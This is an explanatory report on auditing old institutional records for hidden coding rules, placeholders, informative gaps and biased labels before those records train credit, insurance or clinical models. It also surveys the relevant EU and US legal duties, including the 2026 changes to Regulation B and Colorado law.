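### 3. Search for placeholder values

The auditor lists the most common values in each column and looks for spikes, empty ranges and round dates. Suppose a file holds 100,000 customers born over 60 years. Each date of birth should appear about five times, so if 3,000 customers were born on 1 January 1950, nearly all of those dates are placeholders. An empty range can also be a warning sign, as it was in the data on pneumonia patients, which had no heart rates between 40 and 120.

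Some spikes come from rounding rather than placeholders. Many applicants will give their income as exactly £30,000, for example, and the figure is still roughly right. One way to tell a rounded value from a placeholder is to look at what else the people with that value have in common. If most of the 1 January customers joined through one branch in one month, a clerk or a data migration probably supplied the date.

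Searching only for impossible values misses placeholders that look normal. In the data that Gennatas and colleagues used, 54% of patients had no reading for an important measure of lung function. Filling the gaps with the average gave all of these patients a value of 332.6, which is plausible. Counting repeated values would reveal this immediately, since thousands of real measurements don't agree to one decimal place. Neither method would find a default of "male" in a column where half the entries should be male.

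### 4. Train a model on the gaps alone

Next the auditor replaces every entry with a 1 and every gap with a 0, and trains a model to predict the label from these alone. A high AUC means that decisions about what to record predict the label by themselves, while an AUC near 0.5 means that they predict it poorly. This step has to follow the search for placeholders, because otherwise a 0 recorded to mean "not measured" would be replaced with a 1, as if it were a real entry.

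Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, used records from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles to test a model whose only input was whether staff had recorded each of 13 measurements in each hour. It predicted 128 diagnoses with an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for the best model that also had the measurements.

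Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, ran a related test on 42.9 million American hospital admissions. They used basic details about the patient and the admission, plus the charges from the first day, which show what staff ordered but not the results:

| Outcome | AUC from first-day charges | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
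| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose the middle column as a benchmark that a model should beat before anyone claims it can guide doctors. The comparison is rough, because the charges came from 973 hospitals and the full records from two.

A high AUC in this test doesn't prove that anything is wrong. *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* reports that one model's AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.841 when it received markers for missing tests. Two of the useful markers were for missing AFP and PIVKA-II tests, which doctors use to look for liver cancer. A doctor who ordered these tests had probably already seen signs of advanced disease, so the model may have learned from sound clinical judgment.

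Deleting the markers may not remove the signal either. Lipton and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn to recognise filled-in values because they exactly equal zero or the previous reading.

An auditor can also test a finished model by changing which values are missing. *Preserving Informative Presence* describes testing a hospital early-warning score first without laboratory results, then with the recorded results, and finally with the missing results filled in as if every patient had had all 11 tests. If filling the gaps makes a score less accurate, the gaps were probably informative. But the study's main method drew the filled-in values separately for patients who deteriorated and patients who didn't, so the values themselves contained information about the outcome. An auditor should fill the gaps without using the outcome.

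### 5. Split the data at each rule change

The auditor trains a model on records from before a rule change and tests it on records from afterwards, then does the reverse. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may have depended on the old rule. Accuracy also drops simply because time passes, so the auditor should repeat the test around a date when no rule changed and compare the two drops.

The auditor should compare the predicted and actual number of outcomes in each group as well as checking the AUC, which may hardly change even when a small group's risk has tripled. The auditor should also choose split dates from the list of rule changes. Testing every month in a 30-year file would take 359 splits, and a few would look alarming by chance.

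When a rule changes, other things often change too. The team behind the Boston intensive-care data had rebuilt many of the values for a later release, which gave Gennatas and colleagues an unusually clean case. They could train a model on the old version and test it on the new one. Both versions covered the same patients and the same treatment, so any difference in the inputs came from the recoding.

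Splitting the data can't reveal a rule that was already in force when the file began and never changed.

### 6. Compare candidate labels with an independent outcome

The auditor obtains an independent measure of the outcome for a sample of people and checks which candidate label follows it most closely in every group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared predicted costs with illness. Of the eight steps, this gives the most direct evidence of label bias, but it depends on finding a measure that doesn't share the label's faults.

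AEquity is a tool for comparing labels on a small sample. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, built it around an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. The tool measures how the rebuilding error falls as the network sees more records from a group. From the shape of that curve, it estimates how many records the network needs:

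AEq = log₂(estimated number of records)

A difference of 1 in AEq between two groups means one needs twice as many records as the other. If Black and White patients with a "high-risk" label have similar AEq values, the label probably applies to similar kinds of patients in both groups, but if the values differ, it may not.

Gulamali and colleagues tried AEquity on the care-management problem that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. They used 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, and compared three labels. When they defined high-risk patients by total cost, the AEq values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, which means one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When they used the number of active chronic conditions instead, the values did not clearly differ (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). An auditor would therefore have chosen chronic conditions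 over cost, in line with the earlier study. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained under all three labels.

This was a test on a problem with a known answer, and a small difference doesn't prove that a label is right, because a label that overlooked the same illnesses in both groups could also produce one. A large difference doesn't prove that a label is wrong, either. In a national health survey, AEq values for Black and White people differed by 1.00 when the label was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five years, so the researchers chose the five-year label. But a hospice that needs to know who will die this year can't use a five-year label.

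Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone has to collect a better label if every available one is distorted. The tool can also suggest which group to collect more data on. With chest X-rays, following its suggestions reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition. The gains were less consistent with a larger model. Its AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 for pneumonia but fell from 0.744 to 0.737 for a collapsed lung.

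### 7. Ask experts which learned effects look wrong

Doctors can read an additive model's curves one at a time, but that takes patience and some training. Expert-augmented machine learning turns the task into a short survey. Gennatas and colleagues tested it on 24,508 intensive-care patients, using 17 inputs to predict death in hospital:

1. A program built many small decision trees and turned their branches into about 2,000 rules, each describing a group of patients. One rule might cover patients over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is.
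2. A regression kept the 126 rules that were most useful for prediction.
3. Fifteen clinicians compared each group's typical values with those of all patients. They rated the group's risk on a five-point scale without seeing how many of its patients had died.
4. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, then investigated the rules whose two ranks differed most.

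The survey took an average of 41 minutes, and each clinician received $100, or $1,500 in all.

One disagreement concerned patients with very low coma scores, who died less often than the clinicians expected. Staff can't assess the responses of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave such patients the lowest score. Among patients who scored below 8, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without. The original data didn't record who had a tube, so the researchers had to find out from a later release.

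Another disagreement led the researchers to the lung measure with 54% of its values missing. Clinicians rated patients with high readings as low-risk, but the data showed a higher risk. Most patients with a real reading had a breathing tube, and 94% of those without one did not. Some of the model's cut-offs were close to 332.6, the value used to fill in missing readings, and the measure was serving largely as a proxy for whether a patient had a tube. The database didn't record this, but the researchers could predict it from the other inputs with 97% accuracy, so a model can learn a fact that has been left out of the database.

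Experts can miss errors or raise false alarms. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with 25 clinicians and 46 rules about when children could come off a ventilator. The survey took about 20 minutes and revealed no major fault in the data. In the rule with the largest disagreement, the clinicians may have taken "12 hours intubated" to mean that a child was ready after only 12 hours, when it meant that the child had been on the ventilator for 12 hours so far.

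The survey also couldn't fix the label. A child counted as a success only if doctors had removed the tube and the child had managed without it for 48 hours. If doctors waited to remove the tube from a child who could have managed without it, that child counted as a failure. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when doctors choose to remove the tube.

Larger models need filtering before experts review their rules. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes an intensive-care warning system that began with 3,198 rules, which a regression cut to 389 before the review. At the pace of the two earlier surveys, each expert would need two to three hours to review 389 rules and about 20 hours to review the full set.

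### 8. Correct, retrain and test under the new policy

The correction depends on the fault. The auditor might split a code into its two meanings, turn placeholders back into blanks, choose another label or remove a feature. A corrected model may score worse on the old held-out rows, because those rows still follow the old policy.

When Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules that clinicians disagreed with most, the model became less accurate on held-out patients from the old data but more accurate on the recoded patients and on new patients from later years. It also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for a model with all the rules. But accuracy fell when they kept only the 53 rules that clinicians agreed with most.

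The gains in the children's study were much smaller. Removing three rules raised the AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, which Digitale and colleagues consider unlikely to matter in practice. At the first hospital it fell from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could be due to chance.

The next test is to have the corrected model score new cases without showing staff the scores. This reveals technical faults and recent changes in the data, but the new cases are still handled under the current policy. To learn what would happen under a different policy, the institution has to try it on some people, preferably chosen at random.

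### The guarantor bank, audited

The bank that never recorded its guarantors is a hard case for this procedure, because its loan table is accurate and has no gaps:

| Step | What the auditor finds | Reveals the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace fields, interview staff | Every field is sound, but a retired loan officer remembers the guarantors | Yes, if asked about unrecorded conditions |
| Dated codebook | No code changed, but the lending manual contains the rule | Yes |
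| Placeholders | None | No |
| Gaps-only model | AUC of 0.5 | No |
| Split at rule changes | The rule is older than the file | No |
| Independent outcome | Court records confirm the defaults | No |
| Expert review | Being under 25 appears to halve the risk | It raises suspicion |
| Trial under a new policy | Young borrowers without guarantors default more often | Yes |

An auditor who checks only the loan table finds nothing. A loan officer would probably question the effect of age, but someone who had never heard of the guarantors might explain it away by assuming young people take out smaller loans.

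The table would be more informative if the bank had introduced the rule halfway through the period:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers under 25 | 500 | 500 |
| Their defaults | 60 (12%) | 20 (4%) |
| Borrowers 25 and over | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Their defaults | 360 (8%) | 360 (8%) |

Across all 10,000 loans, 8% of each age group default, so age would seem not to matter in a model trained on all of them. A model trained on the first half would predict 60 defaults among the later young borrowers, three times the actual number. But its AUC would fall only from 0.52 to 0.47, so an auditor who checked only AUC could miss the change.

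A general economic recovery is an unlikely explanation, because the rate among older borrowers stayed steady. The bank could still have become pickier about its young customers, and an auditor could rule that out only by checking the lending manual or asking someone who worked there.

If the guarantor rule never changed, the bank needs a trial. It could waive the guarantor for 100 randomly chosen young applicants and decide in advance that nine or more defaults will count as evidence that the model is wrong. If their true default rate is 12%, the trial has about an 86% chance of reaching nine, and the bank should expect eight more defaults than with guarantors. If the true rate is 4%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2%. A hundred loans would be too few to set a price, because 12 defaults would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 20%.

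### Planting errors to test the audit

If an audit finds nothing, the data may be sound or the audit may be weak. The bank could test the audit by planting known errors in a copy of the file, such as two swapped codes or a placeholder in 5% of rows, and counting how many the auditors catch. The test closest to the guarantor problem would be to delete a column the bank does have, such as whether the borrower put up a house as security, and see whether anyone asks about it.

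A related experiment is to change which data enter training and then retrain the model. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues did this with microscope images of tissue in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026). In one task, selecting regions with a rule that took account of empty background gave an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.758 for selecting the same number at random. In a lung cancer task, strictly excluding damaged regions removed about 43% of the available material, but it made little difference when the models trained with and without the exclusion had the same amount of data.

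In a third task, the researchers pasted real defects into the training images, which helped the model handle images that contained many planted defects. The study thus includes both a change in which data was included and planted faults. Because the faults are in images, it doesn't show how well anyone can find a miscoded record, but its design would work for loan files. A bank that usually drops applicants with short credit histories could train one model with them and one without, on equal numbers of rows, and test both on the same new customers.

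### Language models as data auditors

*DBAutoDoc* (Nagarajan and Altman, 2026) estimates that documenting a database of several hundred tables by hand costs $12,000 to $48,000. The paper's system, which combines a language model with statistical checks, costs about $0.70 per 100 tables. On one sample database, 75 of the 84 links between tables that the language model proposed were correct, compared with 15 of the 76 that the statistical method proposed.

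The system scored 96.1% overall on its test databases. But 65% of that score depends on finding the columns that identify rows and link tables, and the rest depends on how many tables and columns received a description. A high score therefore doesn't show that the system interprets codes correctly.

*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) tested that more directly by hiding the column names in public databases and comparing a model's descriptions with human-written ones. In one check, a language model had been relying mostly on the names, scoring 0.752 out of 1 when they were visible and 0.074 when they were hidden.

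Helwig's system lets the model decline to answer and gives it evidence about each column, such as whether the values fit a known pattern. With these checks, the model described 42% of the columns, with an average score of 0.475, compared with 94% and 0.223 without them. If columns without descriptions count as zero, both averages are about 0.2, so the checks mainly prevented bad guesses. They worked less well with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which described 82% of columns until Helwig enforced the limit in code instead of in the prompt.

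The system also decoded 95.5% of 134 ICD-9 diagnosis codes. That is useful for old hospital files, but those codes are public and appear in countless documents, unlike a bank's own employment code 7. A model could also apply the right key to the wrong years, as an analyst could with the race code in the American hospital survey.

Other tests also suggest caution. *Mind the Data Gap* (2024) found that language models did considerably worse at labelling columns from a company's data than from a public collection. *LakeHopper* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 was asked to choose from a fixed list of column types, it gave an answer that wasn't on the list for 14.3% of columns in one collection and 2.7% in another.

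In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added missing values, placeholders such as −1 and 9999, and contradictions to 53 real tables, then asked questions that a model could answer correctly only by dealing with these faults. Using code, o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but its performance fell by 59% on the faulty ones.

Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, gave about half of 500 Amazon product listings the wrong manufacturer. A simple rule flagged every listing whose title didn't mention the manufacturer. These counts follow from the reported error rates:

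| Method | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 244 | 0 | 189 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 205 | 39 | 43 |

The model had learned, for example, that Zone Labs makes ZoneAlarm. Most of the wrong labels it missed were unfamiliar company names that it treated as plausible, which is a concern when using a model to audit old codes. o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current error rates are probably lower.

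A language model might find the guarantor rule by reading decades of manuals and memos and listing the rule changes, but none of these tests covered that task. It may be the most useful job for a model in an audit, provided the model quotes the source passage for each change so that a person can check it.

### False alarms, costs and patterns worth keeping

Faults are rarer in real files than in most tests, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 6 of a bank's 300 columns have a serious fault, and a checker has the same error rates as GPT-4o-mini in Shrestha's test. It would catch about 5 of the 6 but also flag about 49 sound columns, so only about one flag in eleven would be right.

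Experts can also be wrong when they disagree with the data. Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most. Three of these rules led them to the faults involving breathing tubes. In six others, the clinicians seem to have misjudged the risk, mostly by underestimating the danger of poor kidney or liver results. Changing the data to match their opinion in those six cases would have made the model worse. When experts and data disagree, auditors should therefore look for documents or better data before anyone edits the model.

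An institution can begin its audit with the label and the few features that most influence decisions. It doesn't have to apply every step to every field. Interviews and a search for placeholders take days, whereas a new outcome measure or a lending trial can take a year or more.

Some of the patterns an audit finds are worth keeping. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* argues, much as Agniel and colleagues do, that preserving the natural pattern of test orders may help an early-warning model more than giving every patient every test. But *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) warns that changes in practice or policy can alter what a missing value means.

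Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using one model that learns from doctors' actions and another that learns only from the patient's condition. If a doctor's actions after a lung scan imply low risk but a model that reads the scan predicts high risk, someone should look again, because either the doctor has missed something or the model has misread the image.

The bank could likewise keep its current model for forecasting losses on loans with guarantors. It would need to record that the effect of age holds only while the guarantor rule is in force, and make sure anyone proposing to change the rule sees that note first.

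## Documentation and legal duties to examine old data

The bank's note that its age effect depends on the guarantor rule is simple to write, but only after somebody has looked for the rule. European and American laws now require some institutions to examine their models or describe their data. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing inherited errors, because it requires developers to state what they assume their data measures.

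### Datasheets for old records

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the sheet a manufacturer supplies with an electronic component. The people who made the dataset answer questions about each stage of its life. Here is how the guarantor bank might answer some of them, paraphrased, if its staff had only the loan database:

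| Part of the datasheet | Typical question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | To administer loans |
| Composition | Is any information missing? | No, every field is full |
| Collection | Who collected the data, and when? | Branch clerks, most of them now retired |
| Processing | Did you keep the raw data? | Some paper files may survive |
| Uses | Could anything about the data affect future uses? | Nothing known |
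| Distribution | Who may receive the data? | The bank's own analysts |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors? | The computing department |

These answers are all honest, but none mentions the guarantors. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, when they can still write down what they are doing and why. For old records, someone has to reconstruct the answers, with dates, from manuals and interviews, as in the first two steps of an audit.

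Even the makers of new datasets often leave their documentation incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied dataset cards on Hugging Face, which are similar to datasheets but shorter. Fewer than a third of the public datasets had a card that wasn't empty. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, had the least text.

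In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI Repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four public collections. Information about data collection and processing was especially scarce, and auditors of old records need that information most.

These studies measured whether documentation existed, which is easier to check than whether it was accurate. The German Credit dataset had a full codebook for 25 years, but much of it was wrong. The datasets studied were also public, and makers of public datasets expect strangers to use them. A bank's private files may have better internal notes or none at all, and outsiders can't check.

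### Reading gaps as evidence about the institution

Datasheets are meant to record what data is missing, and in 2023 Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi proposed in the New England Journal of Medicine that researchers should also study why it is missing. Ouyang (2023), in *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI*, explains that the three researchers compare biased medical data to the objects archaeologists dig up, which are evidence of how people lived. Developers usually respond to biased data by collecting more from under-represented groups or by generating artificial records. The researchers also want developers to ask what the missing data shows about the hospital, and to bring in a clinician or bioethicist while they are still deciding what the model should predict.

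Blood sugar readings in intensive care are an example of what examining old data could involve. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) suggests that nurses may skip an overnight test because they would have to wake the patient and find an interpreter. The paper cites an analysis of almost 25,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, in which English speakers had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients. After adjustment for how ill patients were, Black patients had theirs measured 6% more often than White patients, and Hispanic patients 11% more often.

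Software that replaces a missing value in a patient's record with an average gives the model a number, but the hospital doesn't learn why the value was missing. A manager who asked might find that the hospital needs interpreters at night and arrange for them, which would improve both patients' care and the next decade of records.

The blanks alone can't establish the reason. The differences in testing are small, and each confidence interval extends down to 1%. Perhaps English speakers ask for more tests, or perhaps nurses leave stable patients to sleep. Someone would have to talk to the night staff to find out. El Mir and colleagues also say that health data is essentially never missing at random, which is too strong, since a broken sensor can lose readings for reasons unrelated to the patient.

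A record can be missing data even when no field is blank. Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to leave intensive care against medical advice, and patients who leave this way have about a 46% higher risk of death over the following eight years. Their hospital records end when they leave. El Mir and colleagues argue that models trained without data on what happened next underestimate how ill these patients are.

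Studying a gap doesn't rule out repairing it. Obermeyer and colleagues did both when they found lower spending on Black patients.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop a system, or have it developed, and put it into use under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider. The article requires the bank to consider where its data came from and why they were originally collected, and to set out its assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The bank must also examine the data for possible biases and identify relevant gaps. Providers have to keep technical documentation, which includes, where relevant, datasheets on the training data.

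If the readmission model fell under Article 10, its developers would have to write something like "we assume that a return to this hospital shows that the patient fell seriously ill again". A reader could then object that some patients go to other hospitals. But the article doesn't require developers to test the assumption against an independent outcome. Developers also can't list an assumption they don't know they are making. For example, a developer who had never heard of the guarantors wouldn't think to write that young borrowers had repaid without help.

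The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so the rules for high-risk uses would not cover the old rating territories.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the duties begin are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old model trained on old records, without meeting Article 10, if the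 model's design stays largely the same.

### American lenders after July 2026

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. A lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would have met that need just as well.

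The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended this in a rule it issued in April 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* removes the "effects test" and states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and reproduces the new wording. A neutral criterion now breaks the federal rule only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for something like race, intending to favour or harm people on that basis.

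The change removes the legal claim best suited to inherited errors, which are rarely intentional. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants from an old branch that served a Black neighbourhood. An applicant could previously have argued that the model would predict default equally well without the branch code. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to show that the lender chose the code because of race.

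The old test was also limited because it compared outcomes and didn't require anyone to examine what a label meant. A lender could therefore defend a score by showing that it predicted recorded defaults.

The bureau argues that its regulation has to match the wording of the Act. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, and that courts can reject the bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. NCLC is an advocacy group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the second suit.

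Other federal agencies have also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, including the Federal Trade Commission in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Borrowers still have two other routes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, so people can still bring them over mortgages. Huskey's case against State Farm relies on the same Act. Several states, including New York and California, also have strong credit discrimination laws, which matter for car loans and credit cards as well.

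The April rule did not change Regulation B's record-keeping requirement. Lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application records for 25 months, but they don't have to keep the codebooks, memos and lending manuals that explain what the records mean.

### Hospitals and insurers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care, applies to American hospitals that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that extended the ban to tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

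The kidney formula with the race term is an obvious target for the rule, whose search begins with inputs. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a harder target because its fault was in the label. The score didn't use race, so a hospital that searched its tools only for race would have missed it. A search that included age and sex would have put the score on the hospital's list, but neither input was the source of the fault.

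Colorado has the most detailed requirements for insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to life, car and health insurers that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, home ownership and court records. They must keep an inventory of these sources and the models that use them, state the purpose of each, and make sure the data suit that purpose. The definition of external data mainly covers data that supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors, so an insurer's own claim history probably falls mostly outside it. For health insurers, the definition also excludes medical records.

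The regulation also requires insurers to test for unfair discrimination by race, but the regulator has been slow to specify the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that insurers don't have to describe any testing in their annual reports until the regulator adopts rules for it.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law that drops impact assessments and the duty of care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires developers who supply a model to others to describe the categories of its training data, but only "to the extent known". That wording could allow developers to leave out a great deal about records whose makers have left.

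A bank that builds a model only for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so it doesn't have to write even that description. Insurers covered by the state's insurance law count as compliant, and health organisations are exempt from most of the act. A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the act.

When a decision goes against someone, the act lets them correct inaccurate personal data but not the resulting score. This would help a borrower whose income a clerk mistyped. It might not help a borrower whose employment code a clerk entered correctly in 1990, but who is now refused because the bank reads that code with the later key, because the stored value is right.

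Insurance commissioners in other states mostly work from a model bulletin that their national association adopted in 2023. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written AI programme that covers, among other things, where their data came from and whether the data suit the purpose. The association has since drafted an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners that several states arranged to try in 2026. These cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, its riskiest systems and their data. An examiner could learn from the answers that a model uses past claim denials, but would have to ask separately how many of those denials the insurer later reversed.

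| Rule | Outcomes for different groups | Documents | Meaning of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examination for possible bias | Yes | Stated assumptions, with no set test |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under the 2026 rule | Intentional discrimination only | Application records and reasons for refusal | No |
| Federal health rule of 2024 | Reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination | No set form | No |
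| Colorado insurance regulation | Required, but without a set method | Yes | In part, since data must suit their purpose |
| Colorado AI law | No | Yes | No |
| Insurance commissioners' bulletin and tool | Questions about the insurer's own tests | Yes | In part, through questions about suitability |

### Lenders may not ask about race

A lender needs to know its applicants' race to compare outcomes by race. Hospitals commonly record race, which let Obermeyer and colleagues compare Black and White patients, but Regulation B forbids most lenders to ask about it. NCLC notes that the 2026 rule didn't change the provisions on what lenders may request. Mortgages are the main exception to this ban, because federal law requires lenders to collect and report the information. A lender may also ask as part of a voluntary self-test, as long as it tells applicants that they don't have to answer.

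For car loans and credit cards, auditors therefore usually estimate race. The standard method, developed at the RAND Corporation, combines a person's surname and address, and a later version adds the first name. Colorado's 2023 draft testing rule for life insurers would have used the later version, according to Troutman Pepper (2023). The calculation is

P(race | surname, area, first name) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race) × P(first name | race)

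The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor multiplies the three numbers for each race and then scales the results to add up to 100%. Here is an invented applicant, with only two groups to keep the sums short:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Race of people with this surname | 40% | 60% |
| Residents of this area, per 100,000 of the group nationally | 4 | 1 |
| Estimate from surname and area | 73% | 27% |
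| People with this first name, per 1,000 of the group | 1 | 2 |
| Estimate from all three | 57% | 43% |

The first estimate is 73% because 40 × 4 = 160, 60 × 1 = 60, and 160 is 73% of their total, 220. Adding the first name doubles the White figure from 60 to 120.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, names and addresses are unrelated. It also works badly for some people, such as women who took their husbands' surnames, because it bases their estimates partly on their husbands' families. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) found that the surname-and-address version most often mistook minority voters for White if they lived in wealthy, highly educated areas. In a lending audit, the Black applicants misclassified this way could well be those with the best finances.

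### How far off an audit can be

Errors about individuals don't always cancel out across a large group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from area A, where each has an 80% chance of being Black, and 1,000 from area B, where the chance is 20%. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, so area A has 800 Black applicants and area B has 200. The lender refuses 26% of applicants in area A and 14% in area B.

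An auditor can count each person in area A as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. This weighted method gives a refusal rate of 23.6% for Black applicants and 16.4% for White ones, a gap of 7.2 points. Another auditor might classify everyone above 50% as Black, which compares area A with area B and gives a gap of 12 points. The true gap could be either of these:

| What the lender does | True gap | Weighted method | 50% cut-off |
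|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 30% of Black and 10% of White applicants in both areas | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Treats everyone in the same area alike | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |

The two lenders have the same refusal rates in each area, so an auditor who has only names and addresses can't tell them apart. The weighted method misses almost two thirds of the first lender's gap, and the cut-off overstates the second lender's gap.

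Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out the general conditions for these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. They also tested both methods on mortgage applications that recorded the applicants' race, using location alone to estimate it. The cut-off method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off chosen, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

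### Should lenders collect race?

The arguments for the ban concern privacy and misuse. People may not want a bank to record their race alongside their debts, where it could leak. A loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race can't easily act on it, and an applicant who has to state it may reasonably wonder why. In 1999, the Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, proposed lifting the ban for most other loans. It decided against this in 2003, partly because lenders might use the information to discriminate.

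The argument for collecting race data is that a model can still learn traces of race from addresses, branch codes and old loan terms, even though the ban keeps race itself out of the lender's files. The privacy argument against collection is also weaker because a lender with names and addresses can already estimate each customer's probable race without asking, and the customer has no chance to correct the estimate. However, a probability of 57% reveals less about a person than their own answer would.

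An institution can collect data on race for an audit without giving it to the model. Ouyang describes research showing that adding a trait such as self-reported race to the model sometimes made medical risk scores worse for minority patients. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act allowed providers to process data on ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that included restricted access and later deletion.

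American small-business lending will have a similar separation. A 2010 federal law requires lenders to ask about the race of business owners and, where feasible, to keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan. Lenders must comply from 1 January 2028, according to the CFPB. But the bureau's May 2026 revision dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report. Researchers will be able to compare how often Black and White owners get loans, but not what they pay or why lenders turn them down.

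Another option is to leave the data with an agency that already holds it, such as the Social Security Administration, whose records the Federal Trade Commission used in its 2007 study of insurance scores. But a bank can't arrange on its own to have its records matched with the agency's.
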